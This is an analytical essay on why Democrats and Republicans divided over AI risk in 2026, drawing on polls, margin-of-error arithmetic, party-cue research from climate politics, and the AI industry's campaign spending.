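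AP-NORC's September poll shows a similar pattern in what people want the government to do about AI. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, protect American workers and promote innovation. They differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults gave high importance to human control, and about as many to protecting workers. It also reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China.

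The agreement on human control is relevant to the most extreme risks, because many safety researchers fear losing control of AI more than any other danger. But hardly anyone would say that humans should lose control of AI, and respondents didn't have to say what they would give up to prevent it. The question about pace comes closer to a real choice, since slower development has drawbacks, and the same respondents were 22 points apart on it.

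Trade-off questions should show best whether people would accept those costs, but few pollsters have published the results by party. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, even though the pollster had just asked them about Trump twice, which could have prompted more partisan answers. But "innovation" is vague, so respondents can rank safety above it without accepting any particular loss.

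Mentioning China seems to make it harder for people to decide whether to slow AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether slowing down to reduce that danger was acceptable if the US might fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead. Goddard gives no percentages by party, so the size of the gap is unclear.

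An earlier Fox News poll also mentioned China but got a different result. Respondents chose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 registered voters chose caution, including majorities of all the groups in the poll, although Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans (Balara, 2025). Politico's respondents had to consider that slowing down could mean falling behind, whereas Fox's only had to choose between two approaches. That may explain much of the difference in results, although the polls were also nine months apart.

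### The margin of error on a gap

The margin of error that pollsters publish applies to a single percentage for the full sample. The margin for a partisan gap, such as AP-NORC's 22-point gap on pace, is considerably larger because the gap is a difference between two percentages, each from a smaller group.

For a simple random sample of *n* people, a fraction *p* of whom give some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

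1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the poll's figure will be within that distance of the true one. Pollsters normally publish the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is largest. For AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents, that margin would be 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9.

The published margin is larger because the respondents don't match the population exactly. AP-NORC (2026) corrects for this by weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the country on characteristics including the 2024 presidential vote. Weighting makes the sample more representative but less precise. Statisticians express the loss as the design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

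(2.9 / 2.12)² ≈ 1.9.

The 2,140 interviews are therefore about as precise as 1,140 interviews from a simple random sample.

If the poll included 900 Democrats and 900 Republicans, and the design effect was the same 1.9 in each party, each party's margin of error would be that of a simple random sample multiplied by the square root of 1.9.

- For the 76% of Democrats who said "too fast", the margin is about 3.8 points.
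- For the 54% of Republicans, it is about 4.5 points, because 54% is closer to one half.
- For the gap, it is √(3.8² + 4.5²), or about 5.9 points.

The margin of error for the partisan gap is smaller than 8.3 points, the sum of the two groups' margins, because the sampling errors in the two groups are independent and will seldom both be large and push the gap the same way.

The party sizes in this calculation are assumptions, but changing them would not affect the result much. In April, AP-NORC (2026) polled 2,596 adults, of whom 1,198 were Democrats and 882 were Republicans, counting people who lean toward a party. If the September sample had the same proportions, it would contain about 990 Democrats and 730 Republicans, and the margin of error on the gap would be 6.2 points. The true gap was therefore probably between 16 and 28 points.

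Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from sampling error. Annenberg found a 5-point gap on whether AI will be bad for the country, but its party sizes (643 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the summer) and design effect of 1.67 give that gap a margin of error of about 7 points, so the parties may not have differed at all. The 6-point gap that Gottfried and colleagues found on nearly the same question is more reliable, because Pew interviewed more than 2,200 people in each party and the margin on the gap is about 3 points. Together, the two results suggest a real but small difference in what Democrats and Republicans expect from AI.

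### Why figures from different pollsters do not form a trend

In 2026, the share of adults who said AI is developing too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll, 71% in YouGov's May poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. If the three polls are treated as one series, worry appears to have risen in the spring and fallen back by the autumn.

But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 16% of respondents chose "not sure", while YouGov's three published answers add up to 100% without a "not sure" group. Among the people who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". With that figure in place of 63%, the same three polls show a steady fall, so the direction of the trend depends on how one treats people who don't know.

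Another problem with party figures is that pollsters define the parties differently. AP-NORC, Annenberg and Pew count leaners (independents who lean toward a party) as party members, while YouGov and Gallup report independents separately. Leaners are usually less partisan than people who name a party, so leaving them out tends to widen the gap. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. If leaners made up a quarter of each party and answered as independents did overall, including them would change the party figures to 51% and 33% and shrink the gap from 24 points to 18. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because leaners resemble their party more than the average independent does.

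These differences make it hard to compare the partisan gaps on the pace of AI, which were 9 points in YouGov's May poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll. The Democratic figures were almost the same, at 77% and 76%, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 13-point difference between the gaps. If YouGov interviewed 500 people in each party with a similar design effect, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points, though this calculation is only rough for a panel of volunteers. The treatment of leaners can't explain the difference either, since it should have made YouGov's gap the larger one. Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI that summer, but differences in the panels or the answer options could have produced the same result.

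The partisan gap varies between polls even on a narrow subject such as people's own jobs. In the Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, a gap of 8 points. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from February and March, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, a gap of 18 points.

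Most of these problems are avoided when one pollster repeats the same question. Annenberg's surveys are the best example from 2026, because 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the summer survey had also answered the winter one. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap went from 24 points to 22, a change far too small to distinguish from chance. If opinion on regulation changed at all in those four months, it changed in much the same way in both parties.

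Individual opinions were less stable than these totals. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers in the two surveys about AI's expected effect on the country, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. Some of the inconsistency comes from people choosing carelessly between neighboring answers. The rest suggests that many people don't yet hold a firm view, which would make it easier for party leaders to persuade them.

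Annenberg's two surveys and Pew's June survey took place before the autumn polls that found large gaps on risk and pace, so they can't show what happened afterwards. The repeated questions show that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats until at least 2023, that the two parties were equally concerned by mid-2025, and that there was a large gap over regulation by early 2026. It is uncertain whether the gap over the dangers themselves widened during 2026.

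### The gap compared with climate

The most comparable survey questions on the two issues are about whether the government is doing too little. Democrats and Republicans are 56 points apart on climate in Kennedy and Pula's 2026 figures, and 22 points apart on AI regulation in Annenberg's latest figures. The largest gap on AI in the table, 24 points, is also less than half the 54-point gap in Gallup's 2026 poll on whether the effects of global warming have begun.

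AI differs from climate change in where the parties stand as well as in how far apart they are. Most Democrats hold a view about the causes of climate change that most Republicans don't share. On AI, more than half of Republicans say it is developing too fast and the government has done too little to regulate it. A Republican politician who supports stricter AI rules agrees with most of the party's voters, which is rarely true of one who supports stricter emissions rules.

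The partisan gap on AI looks more like the gap on climate in its early years as a political issue. In 1997, Gallup found gaps of 1 to 15 points on global warming, depending on the question. The gaps on whether AI will do harm are in the same range, at 5 to 13 points. The gaps on AI's pace, its regulation and the seriousness of its risks are larger, at 22 to 24 points. They fall between the gaps Gallup found on whether warming had begun, which were 13 points in 2001 and 35 points in 2008.

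Partisan gaps on AI reached this size quickly, since most Americans had not used a modern chatbot before ChatGPT's release in 2022. However, Democrats and Republicans disagree about far more now than they did in 1997, so a new issue can become tied to more existing disagreements. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, found the relative lack of polarization on AI striking for that reason. Even AI's environmental effects divided the parties less than one might expect. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats* reports a 2025 poll in which Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about AI's impact on the environment, the smallest gap for any industry in the poll.

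Most voters still have more pressing concerns than AI. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Noel argues that parties fight over whatever voters care about, which implies that the partisan gap should grow if AI keeps rising on that list.

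Democrats and Republicans began nearly level on climate, and Democrats then grew steadily more worried relative to Republicans. On AI, Republicans were at first more worried by about 15 points, but the gap reversed within four years. Because of that reversal, the size of the AI gap in 2026 is a less reliable guide to the future than a climate gap of the same size would have been.

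## What party leaders tell their voters

Few voters can check claims about the climate or AI for themselves, so many rely on politicians they already trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes this as a mental shortcut and says that party cues are often unreliable. There is good evidence that cues from political elites helped divide the public on climate. Donald Trump has mostly favored speed and few rules for AI, while leading Democrats have become more critical of it, so their cues match the direction of the partisan gap in 2026. But prominent Republicans contradict Trump, and the gap over regulation was already large early in 2026, before Democrats had done most of their campaigning on the subject.

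### How a cue changes an opinion

In the standard account, from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), a politician's message has to pass through several steps before it affects what a voter tells a pollster.

1. The voter hears the message. People who follow politics closely hear far more messages than people who don't.
2. The voter recognizes which party the speaker belongs to, or at least which side the message favors.
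3. The voter accepts or rejects the message. People tend to accept messages from their own side and resist those from the other, but only if they have noticed which side is speaking.
4. When a pollster calls, the voter answers from whatever accepted messages come to mind, so recent and frequent ones count for more.

The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

P(change) = P(hearing it) × P(accepting it, once heard).

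Paying attention to politics makes people more likely to hear a message, but also better at spotting and rejecting the other party's messages. People who ignore politics might be easier to persuade, but few messages reach them.

An invented example shows why party leaders' messages divide the public only when they are clear and opposed. Suppose that attentive voters have an 80% chance of hearing what each party's leaders say about AI. They accept half of the messages they hear from their own party and a tenth of those from the other. Each accepted message moves a voter one step towards or away from worry about AI. The table gives the net number of steps towards worry per 100 voters.

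| What leaders say | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' leaders warn about AI | +48 | +48 | 0 |
| Democratic leaders warn, Republican leaders reassure | +32 | −32 | 64 |
| Democratic leaders warn, Republican leaders split evenly | +40 | +8 | 32 |

For example, when Republican leaders all reassure, Democratic voters take 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 steps towards worry because of their own leaders and 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 steps back because of Republican leaders. If Republican leaders split evenly, the difference between the parties' voters halves. Among inattentive voters with a 20% chance of hearing each message, every figure would be a quarter as large. The differences would shrink further if those voters often failed to recognize the speaker's party.

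If cues cause a partisan gap, it should therefore appear first and grow widest among people who follow politics.

### The evidence from climate

The broadest comparison of elite cues with other causes is a statistical analysis of how Americans' concern about climate change rises and falls. The analysis, described by the Columbia University news site State of the Planet (2012), explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern. Media coverage mattered, but that coverage depended largely on elite cues and the economy.

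The researchers later extended this work to the end of 2013, combining 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern. They compared five possible causes: extreme weather, the public's access to accurate scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and campaigning by the movements for and against climate action. Elite cues, campaigning, extreme weather and the economy all influenced concern. Giving the public more scientific information had no effect.

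The analysis had only 52 data points for a model with many causes, and the researchers warn that this is too few for firm causal conclusions. It also tracked only national concern, which can stay the same while the parties move apart. The results are therefore better evidence that cues change overall opinion than that they widen the gap between the parties.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked more directly at why Republicans came to doubt climate science. They used nearly 200 polls to measure climate skepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014, and used automated analysis of news stories to track possible causes, including cues from each party. Skepticism changed along with these cues, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole, and the link was strongest for cues from Democrats.

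Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters saw Democratic politicians take up climate change and moved the other way, which they call a backlash. Because two trends can coincide without one causing the other, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The results were further evidence that cues affect opinion, though these volunteers may not respond as the whole public would.

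If Democratic warnings caused a backlash among Republican voters, Democrats could make those voters less worried about AI just by campaigning against it. A partisan gap could then open more easily even if Republican leaders were divided. In the invented example, suppose that Republican voters moved one step away in response to a tenth of the Democratic warnings they heard, instead of accepting a tenth. With Republican leaders evenly split, the gap between the parties would be 48 steps instead of 32.

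Party leaders' cues influence voters more on some subjects than on others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two issues on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. How much news conservatives consumed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. Tesler's survey experiment also suggests that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, while a growing consensus in Congress on evolution would make no difference.

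Tesler found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. The United States was also the only country in the comparison where interest in politics significantly predicted both doubt among conservatives and belief among liberals. A general conservative distrust of science can't easily explain either finding, because it should have existed in the 1990s and in other countries too.

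Opinion on evolution probably responds less to party cues because many people learn their views on it from their religion, long before they hear a politician discuss it. Most people have no comparable source for their views on AI, and many don't yet hold a firm view, so opinion on AI looks more like opinion on climate in the 1990s than opinion on evolution. But people use AI themselves, and some will lose work to it. Personal experience could make their views on AI less responsive to party cues, which it did not do for climate change in its early years as a political issue.

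### Experiments with Trump's cues

The best test of whether voters follow a leader is to have the leader take both sides of an issue, and Trump has done so on several. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used his contradictory statements to separate loyalty to party from loyalty to policy. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, Barber and Pope surveyed 1,300 Americans on issues including abortion, guns, climate change and the minimum wage. Some respondents read that Trump held a liberal position, some that he held a conservative one, and a control group read nothing about him.

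Many people moved towards whichever position they were told Trump held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics moved most. The last group's response fits Zaller's account, because uninformed people usually don't hear such cues and the experiment guaranteed that everyone did.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) reports a second experiment, which tested whether people still follow Trump on issues they care about. Before the 2018 midterm elections, 978 people rated how much they cared about a range of issues. After the election, they gave their positions on 20 policies. For each policy, they were randomly assigned to see a liberal cue from Trump, a conservative one or none. On climate, respondents read that Trump believed, or did not believe, that humans are the largest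 contributor to climate change, and then gave their own view (wording from the online supplemental materials).

The researchers scored each answer as 1 for the liberal position, −1 for the conservative position and 0 for "don't know". A shift of 0.24 is equivalent to 12 of every 100 people switching from the conservative position to the liberal one. The table gives the average shift among Republicans who saw a cue, compared with Republicans who saw none.

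| Cue | All Republicans | Cared "not at all" about the issue | Cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump takes the liberal position | 0.24 towards liberal | 0.32 towards liberal | 0.22 towards liberal |
| Trump takes the conservative position | 0.15 towards conservative | 0.06 towards conservative | 0.18 towards conservative |

Republicans who cared about an issue were harder to move to the left and easier to move to the right than those who didn't, but these differences are uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The evidence that Republicans followed Trump in both directions is much firmer.

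Democrats hardly reacted to Trump's positions. On average, they moved 0.02 away from the liberal position when he took it and 0.01 towards the conservative position when he took that one, and neither shift can be distinguished from zero. That is some evidence against a general backlash. But the estimates in the supplement imply that Democrats who didn't care about an issue moved about 0.16 away from the liberal position when they heard that Trump held it. If that imprecise result is real, backlash is most likely on issues that people haven't thought much about, which for many voters still include AI.

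None of the 20 policies in the experiment concerned AI, but the results suggest how Republicans will respond to Trump's position on it. His call for fewer rules on AI fits his party's usual view of business regulation, so it should persuade the Republicans who care most about AI at least as well as it persuades other Republicans. Republican opinion could also move back quickly, because many Republicans would probably follow Trump if he endorsed strict rules for AI, as they did when he was shown taking liberal positions.

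Republicans may hear one thing from Trump and another from their governor or senator. Barber and Pope cite earlier research in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the effect of its cues. A direct test for AI would ask people about the same policy with Trump's name attached, with his name and a dissenting Republican's, and with no name. Battiston and colleagues deliberately left party names out of their experiment, so it cannot show how disagreement among Republican leaders affects voters' views on AI.

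### What leaders have said and done about AI

Local politicians disagreed about regulating AI before national leaders took clear sides. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans did, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16.

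The officials' expectations of AI differed much less by party. Across both surveys, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a threat to American democracy. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of these questions. They disagreed more about remedies: Democrats were more supportive of higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies and audits of AI systems used in hiring. The public showed the same pattern in 2026. Some of the gap on regulation therefore doesn't depend on what party leaders say about AI, because Democrats and Republicans already disagree about regulation in general.

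National leaders soon gave clearer signals. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that set new standards for AI safety and security. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that summer, focused on deregulation and on building infrastructure.

Congress gave a more confusing signal. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for 10 years. Members of both parties objected. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) notes that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, broke with its sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas,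 because it would have overridden her state's AI laws. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with Cruz in the majority.

A voter who followed that vote would have learned almost nothing about how the parties differ on AI. But Democrats later turned the House vote into a partisan cue. In October 2026, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together planned to spend $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans in competitive districts for voting to block state AI rules. All four had voted for the whole budget bill, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of its AI provision. Curi reports that the group chose this attack because its polls showed voters were more concerned about blocking state rules than about data centers.

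Trump kept trying to limit state AI laws after the Senate vote. In December 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. According to Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (May 2026), his administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, which included transparency requirements for AI companies. Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative who wrote the bill, publicly complained about interference by "an unelected federal bureaucrat".

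Other Republicans have dissented too:

- Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. He also proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida, which failed.
- Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, has sponsored AI bills with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, including one to set up a federal program to test advanced systems for catastrophic risks.
- Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, has defended the states' power to regulate AI.

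DeSantis and Cox object mainly over who should write the rules, so a Republican voter can agree with them about states' rights without becoming more worried about AI. Hawley's bill is a clearer warning about the technology itself, but a senator gets far less attention than a president. Republican leaders therefore give voters mixed cues on AI, though probably less mixed than the number of prominent dissenters suggests.

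Republicans also argue about who speaks for their side. Humans First, a group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, protests against data centers and calls for an "America First" AI policy. Axios reports that conservative outlets have disavowed it, and that critics call it a front aligned with the left. If Republican voters believe those critics, they may reject the group's warnings as the other party's message.

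Democratic leaders' messages about AI were less frequent at first but have become more uniform. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centers. In 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium, which lasts one year. State senator Kristen Gonzalez had wanted three years and is trying to extend it, according to Axios. Hochul and Gonzalez, the two Democrats most involved, disagree about how long the restriction should last, whereas Republicans are divided over whether to restrict AI at all.

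Democrats who may run for president in 2028 are also talking more about technology. Mills and Curi report that the research firm Upswing studied 21 potential candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts and 3,868 press releases from 16 officeholders, dated between January 1 and October 15, 2026. Over that period, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases.

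These figures overstate how much the candidates said about AI risk. Upswing counted mentions of technology in general, whether or not they were warnings, and the most common subjects in the releases were data centers and phone bans in schools. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation and has an interest in showing that politicians care about it. The count also covers only Democrats, so it can't show whether Republicans began to talk about technology just as often.

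Trump's own message became less consistent in the fall. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", a word he has long used for climate change. It was his plainest cue yet that Republicans need not worry. In early November, he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed robust regulation. A Republican who heard all three statements could reasonably conclude that AI is somewhat dangerous but that strict rules are a mistake.

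### The China race as a reason not to slow down

The November remark about guardrails used the main Republican argument against slowing AI development, which is that China would take the lead. Roughly, the argument is that advanced AI will bring great economic and military power, and that China will keep developing it whatever the United States does. By this reasoning, if Americans slow down, the dangers of AI will remain and a rival government will control the most powerful systems.

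Politico reports that the White House has based much of its case on this argument and warns of catastrophic risks if China dominates the world market. When Hochul announced her moratorium on data centers in New York, a White House official told Axios that Democrats wanted to "weaken America's competitive edge over China in the AI race".

The argument about losing to China has an advantage over denying the danger of AI as a party cue, because most Republicans already see some risk in AI and can accept the argument without changing their minds. They only have to believe that losing to China would be worse. If the argument is persuading them, Republicans and Democrats should differ more over how fast AI is developed and how it is regulated than over whether it is dangerous. The polls only partly fit this prediction, because the partisan gap on whether the risks are very serious is as large as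 any other.

The argument is strongest against a halt by the United States alone. It is weaker against rules that would barely delay developers, such as many protections for children, and against a slowdown that China also agreed to. Its supporters can reply that China might secretly break such an agreement, so the dispute depends partly on whether each country could check that the other was complying.

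A similar argument appeared in early climate politics. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, including China. Gallup found only small partisan gaps on global warming that year. The parties still divided on climate during the following decade, so the 99–1 vote on state AI laws is weak evidence that they will continue to agree on AI.

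So far, the China argument has persuaded only some of Trump's voters. Politico asked them whether it was better to make AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or to develop it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Those who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42% choosing each option. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to follow.

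### Whether the gap followed the cues

Republicans' concern about AI in daily life fell between Pew's surveys of 2023 and June 2025, about when cue theory predicts. In that period, their party promised to repeal Biden's order and Trump began promoting AI as president. But the White House effect could have produced the same drop without any message about AI, and two surveys are too few to show whether Republicans' views changed before or after Trump spoke.

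The gap over regulation is harder to date. Eichen and colleagues polled Americans in April 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order but before the Senate vote. They found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, a gap of 12 points before any controls. Party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology, education, income and other characteristics, so they describe the parties as "of one mind". But ideology and party overlap so heavily that controlling for ideology can hide much of party's effect.

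In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point partisan gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap may have doubled during a year in which party leaders gave opposing cues. The increase might also reflect a difference in the questions, because Annenberg asked about the government's record under a Republican president and Eichen's team asked about a general principle.

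The timing suggests that the 2028 contenders are not the main cause of the partisan gap. Their mentions of technology multiplied during 2026, but the gap Annenberg measured was already large early that year and had not grown by the summer. The director of Reset Tech's American operations told Mills and Curi that AI regulation had become a top issue only in the six months before the end of October. The contenders seem to have followed their voters more than they led them. Their campaigning could still widen the gap by persuading more Democrats or by provoking the kind of backlash that Merkley and Stecula found on climate.

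Trump's "hoax" remark came four days before YouGov began the September poll that found a 24-point gap on whether the risks of AI are very serious. The remark may have contributed to that gap, but without a poll that asked the same question just before September 14, there is no way to know how much of the gap already existed.

Comparing topics gives cue theory somewhat better support. In Annenberg's summer survey, the partisan gap was narrow on children's online safety, which Blackburn cited when she defended state laws, and wide on the environment, where party leaders have long disagreed. Zaller would predict this pattern, but it could also arise if politicians agree where their voters already do.

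The theory also predicts that the gap should be widest among people who follow politics, since they hear the most cues. Tesler could test this for climate because the surveys measured how much news people took in. For AI, the closest comparison is between Trump's MAGA voters and his other voters, but it measures loyalty to Trump more than attention to politics.

Politico found differences between MAGA voters and Trump's other voters that we would expect if voters were following his cues. Among MAGA voters, 42% said that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51% of his other voters. MAGA voters were also 12 points less likely to put safety ahead of beating China. But they may have agreed with Trump about business and technology before they joined his movement. And after he had pressed for faster AI development for more than a year, they were still evenly divided over whether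 speed should come before safety.

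## What the industry has at stake and where its money goes

Companies that would lose money under new rules can fund research that casts doubt on the danger and donate to politicians who oppose the rules. Fossil-fuel companies did both on climate, and over time they gave a growing share of their donations to Republicans. AI companies also have enormous sums at stake. But in 2026 their largest election committees backed candidates from both parties, several chief executives called for slower development, and committees that favor regulation outspent those that oppose it. Campaign money therefore explains little of the partisan gap on AI risk so far. The companies' closeness to Trump may explain more, because Democrats and Republicans now hold different opinions of several of the companies.

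### How concentrated stakes can divide the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot to lose often defeats a large group with a little to gain. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies a total of $10 billion and give 250 million adults benefits worth a total of $20 billion. Each company would lose $2 billion, so it could sensibly spend many millions to stop the rule. Each adult would gain $80, which is hardly worth an afternoon of campaigning. The companies may well win, even though the rule's benefits would be twice its costs.

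Companies can fight regulation in this way without dividing the parties. If they support friendly politicians on both sides, both parties become a little more reluctant to regulate. A split is more likely if the companies find one party more helpful and shift their money towards it. That party's leaders then have more reason to repeat the companies' arguments to their voters, and the other party has more reason to attack the companies. For AI, each party's share of the money therefore matters more than the total.

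### What fossil-fuel money did

The sociologist Justin Farrell studied the first part of this process in *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change* (2016). He collected 40,785 texts that 164 organizations opposed to climate action produced between 1993 and 2013, and analyzed them with a topic model, a program that finds themes from words that tend to occur together. He compared organizations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations with those that had not. The funded organizations were more likely to produce polarizing texts and wrote about different themes.

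Farrell's study shows that the money and the messages were correlated, but the donors may have picked organizations that already held these views. He also measured what the organizations wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what voters came to believe.

Campaign donations became more partisan over the same years. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, Republicans received roughly two-thirds of the oil and gas industry's donations in the early 1990s and almost nine-tenths by 2012. The shift began before the partisan gap on climate opened and continued as the gap grew. *Oil and Gas Companies Invest in Legislators That Vote Against the Environment* (Goldberg et al., 2020) found that the companies gave more to members of Congress who had already voted against environmental bills. It found less evidence that the donations changed members' later votes. The donations seem to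 have been a response to the division in Congress at least as much as a cause of it.

In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger compared climate policy in the United States, Norway and Australia. He found that carbon-intensive industries had allies on both sides of politics, with business owners influencing parties of the right and industrial unions influencing parties of the left. This "double representation", as he calls it, allowed the industries to delay climate policy whoever was in power. The 95–0 Senate resolution of 1997 illustrates this, since its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

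The industry therefore had concentrated stakes for years while the parties stayed close. Those stakes alone are a poor explanation of the climate split, which suggests that the industry's move towards one party contributed more to it.

### What AI companies could lose

The AI industry is more concentrated than the fossil-fuel industry, which has thousands of producers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes a very small group of companies, executives and investors, including the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, the chipmaker Nvidia, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. By Olson's logic, a group this small should be able to organize easily.

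The industry also has a great deal to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, while the whole American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025. Investors are paying mainly for future growth, which strict limits could prevent.

The cost of regulation depends on the rule. Strict climate policy threatens fossil fuel companies' main business because it means selling much less coal, oil and gas. Most AI bills require much less, such as safety standards or published test results, which a company worth $1 trillion can easily afford. A ban on superintelligence would cost AI companies far more. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race, supports such a ban. If politicians begin to debate bans seriously, AI companies will have a much stronger reason to choose a side.

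Few regions depend on AI for jobs the way parts of West Virginia and Wyoming depended on coal. A data center needs many construction workers but few permanent staff, and AI developers' employees live mostly around San Francisco and Seattle, in heavily Democratic districts. Members of Congress therefore have fewer local jobs to defend. The industry does have its own version of double representation, with ties to both parties through venture capitalists close to the Trump administration and many employees and donors who are Democrats.

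### Executives who announce the danger

Fossil-fuel companies paid people to question the danger of their products, whereas leading AI executives warn of the danger themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

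Climate politics has no close parallel to AI companies' warnings that a product they are still developing could cause a catastrophe. The nearest is probably the U.S. Climate Action Partnership of 2007, in which BP's American branch and several power companies joined environmental groups to ask Congress for mandatory limits on emissions. None of the companies gave such a warning, and BP left the partnership in 2010.

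Self-interest may explain some of the executives' support. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a law that slows every company hurts each one much less. Rules can also burden small competitors more than large ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

AI industry leaders have said publicly that AI is dangerous, so whatever their motive, the industry is badly placed to fund doubt about the danger. Its political advocates mostly talk about AI's benefits and the race with China. In an interview for *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the industry's largest election committee, talked about new jobs and better health care, and asked whether people would rather have the United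 States or China in control. He also dismissed one supporter of regulation as a tool of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. That criticism attacks the people who warn about AI but doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous.

The industry's spending has also conflicted with its executives' statements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the committee that Vlasto speaks for, which wants light regulation. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

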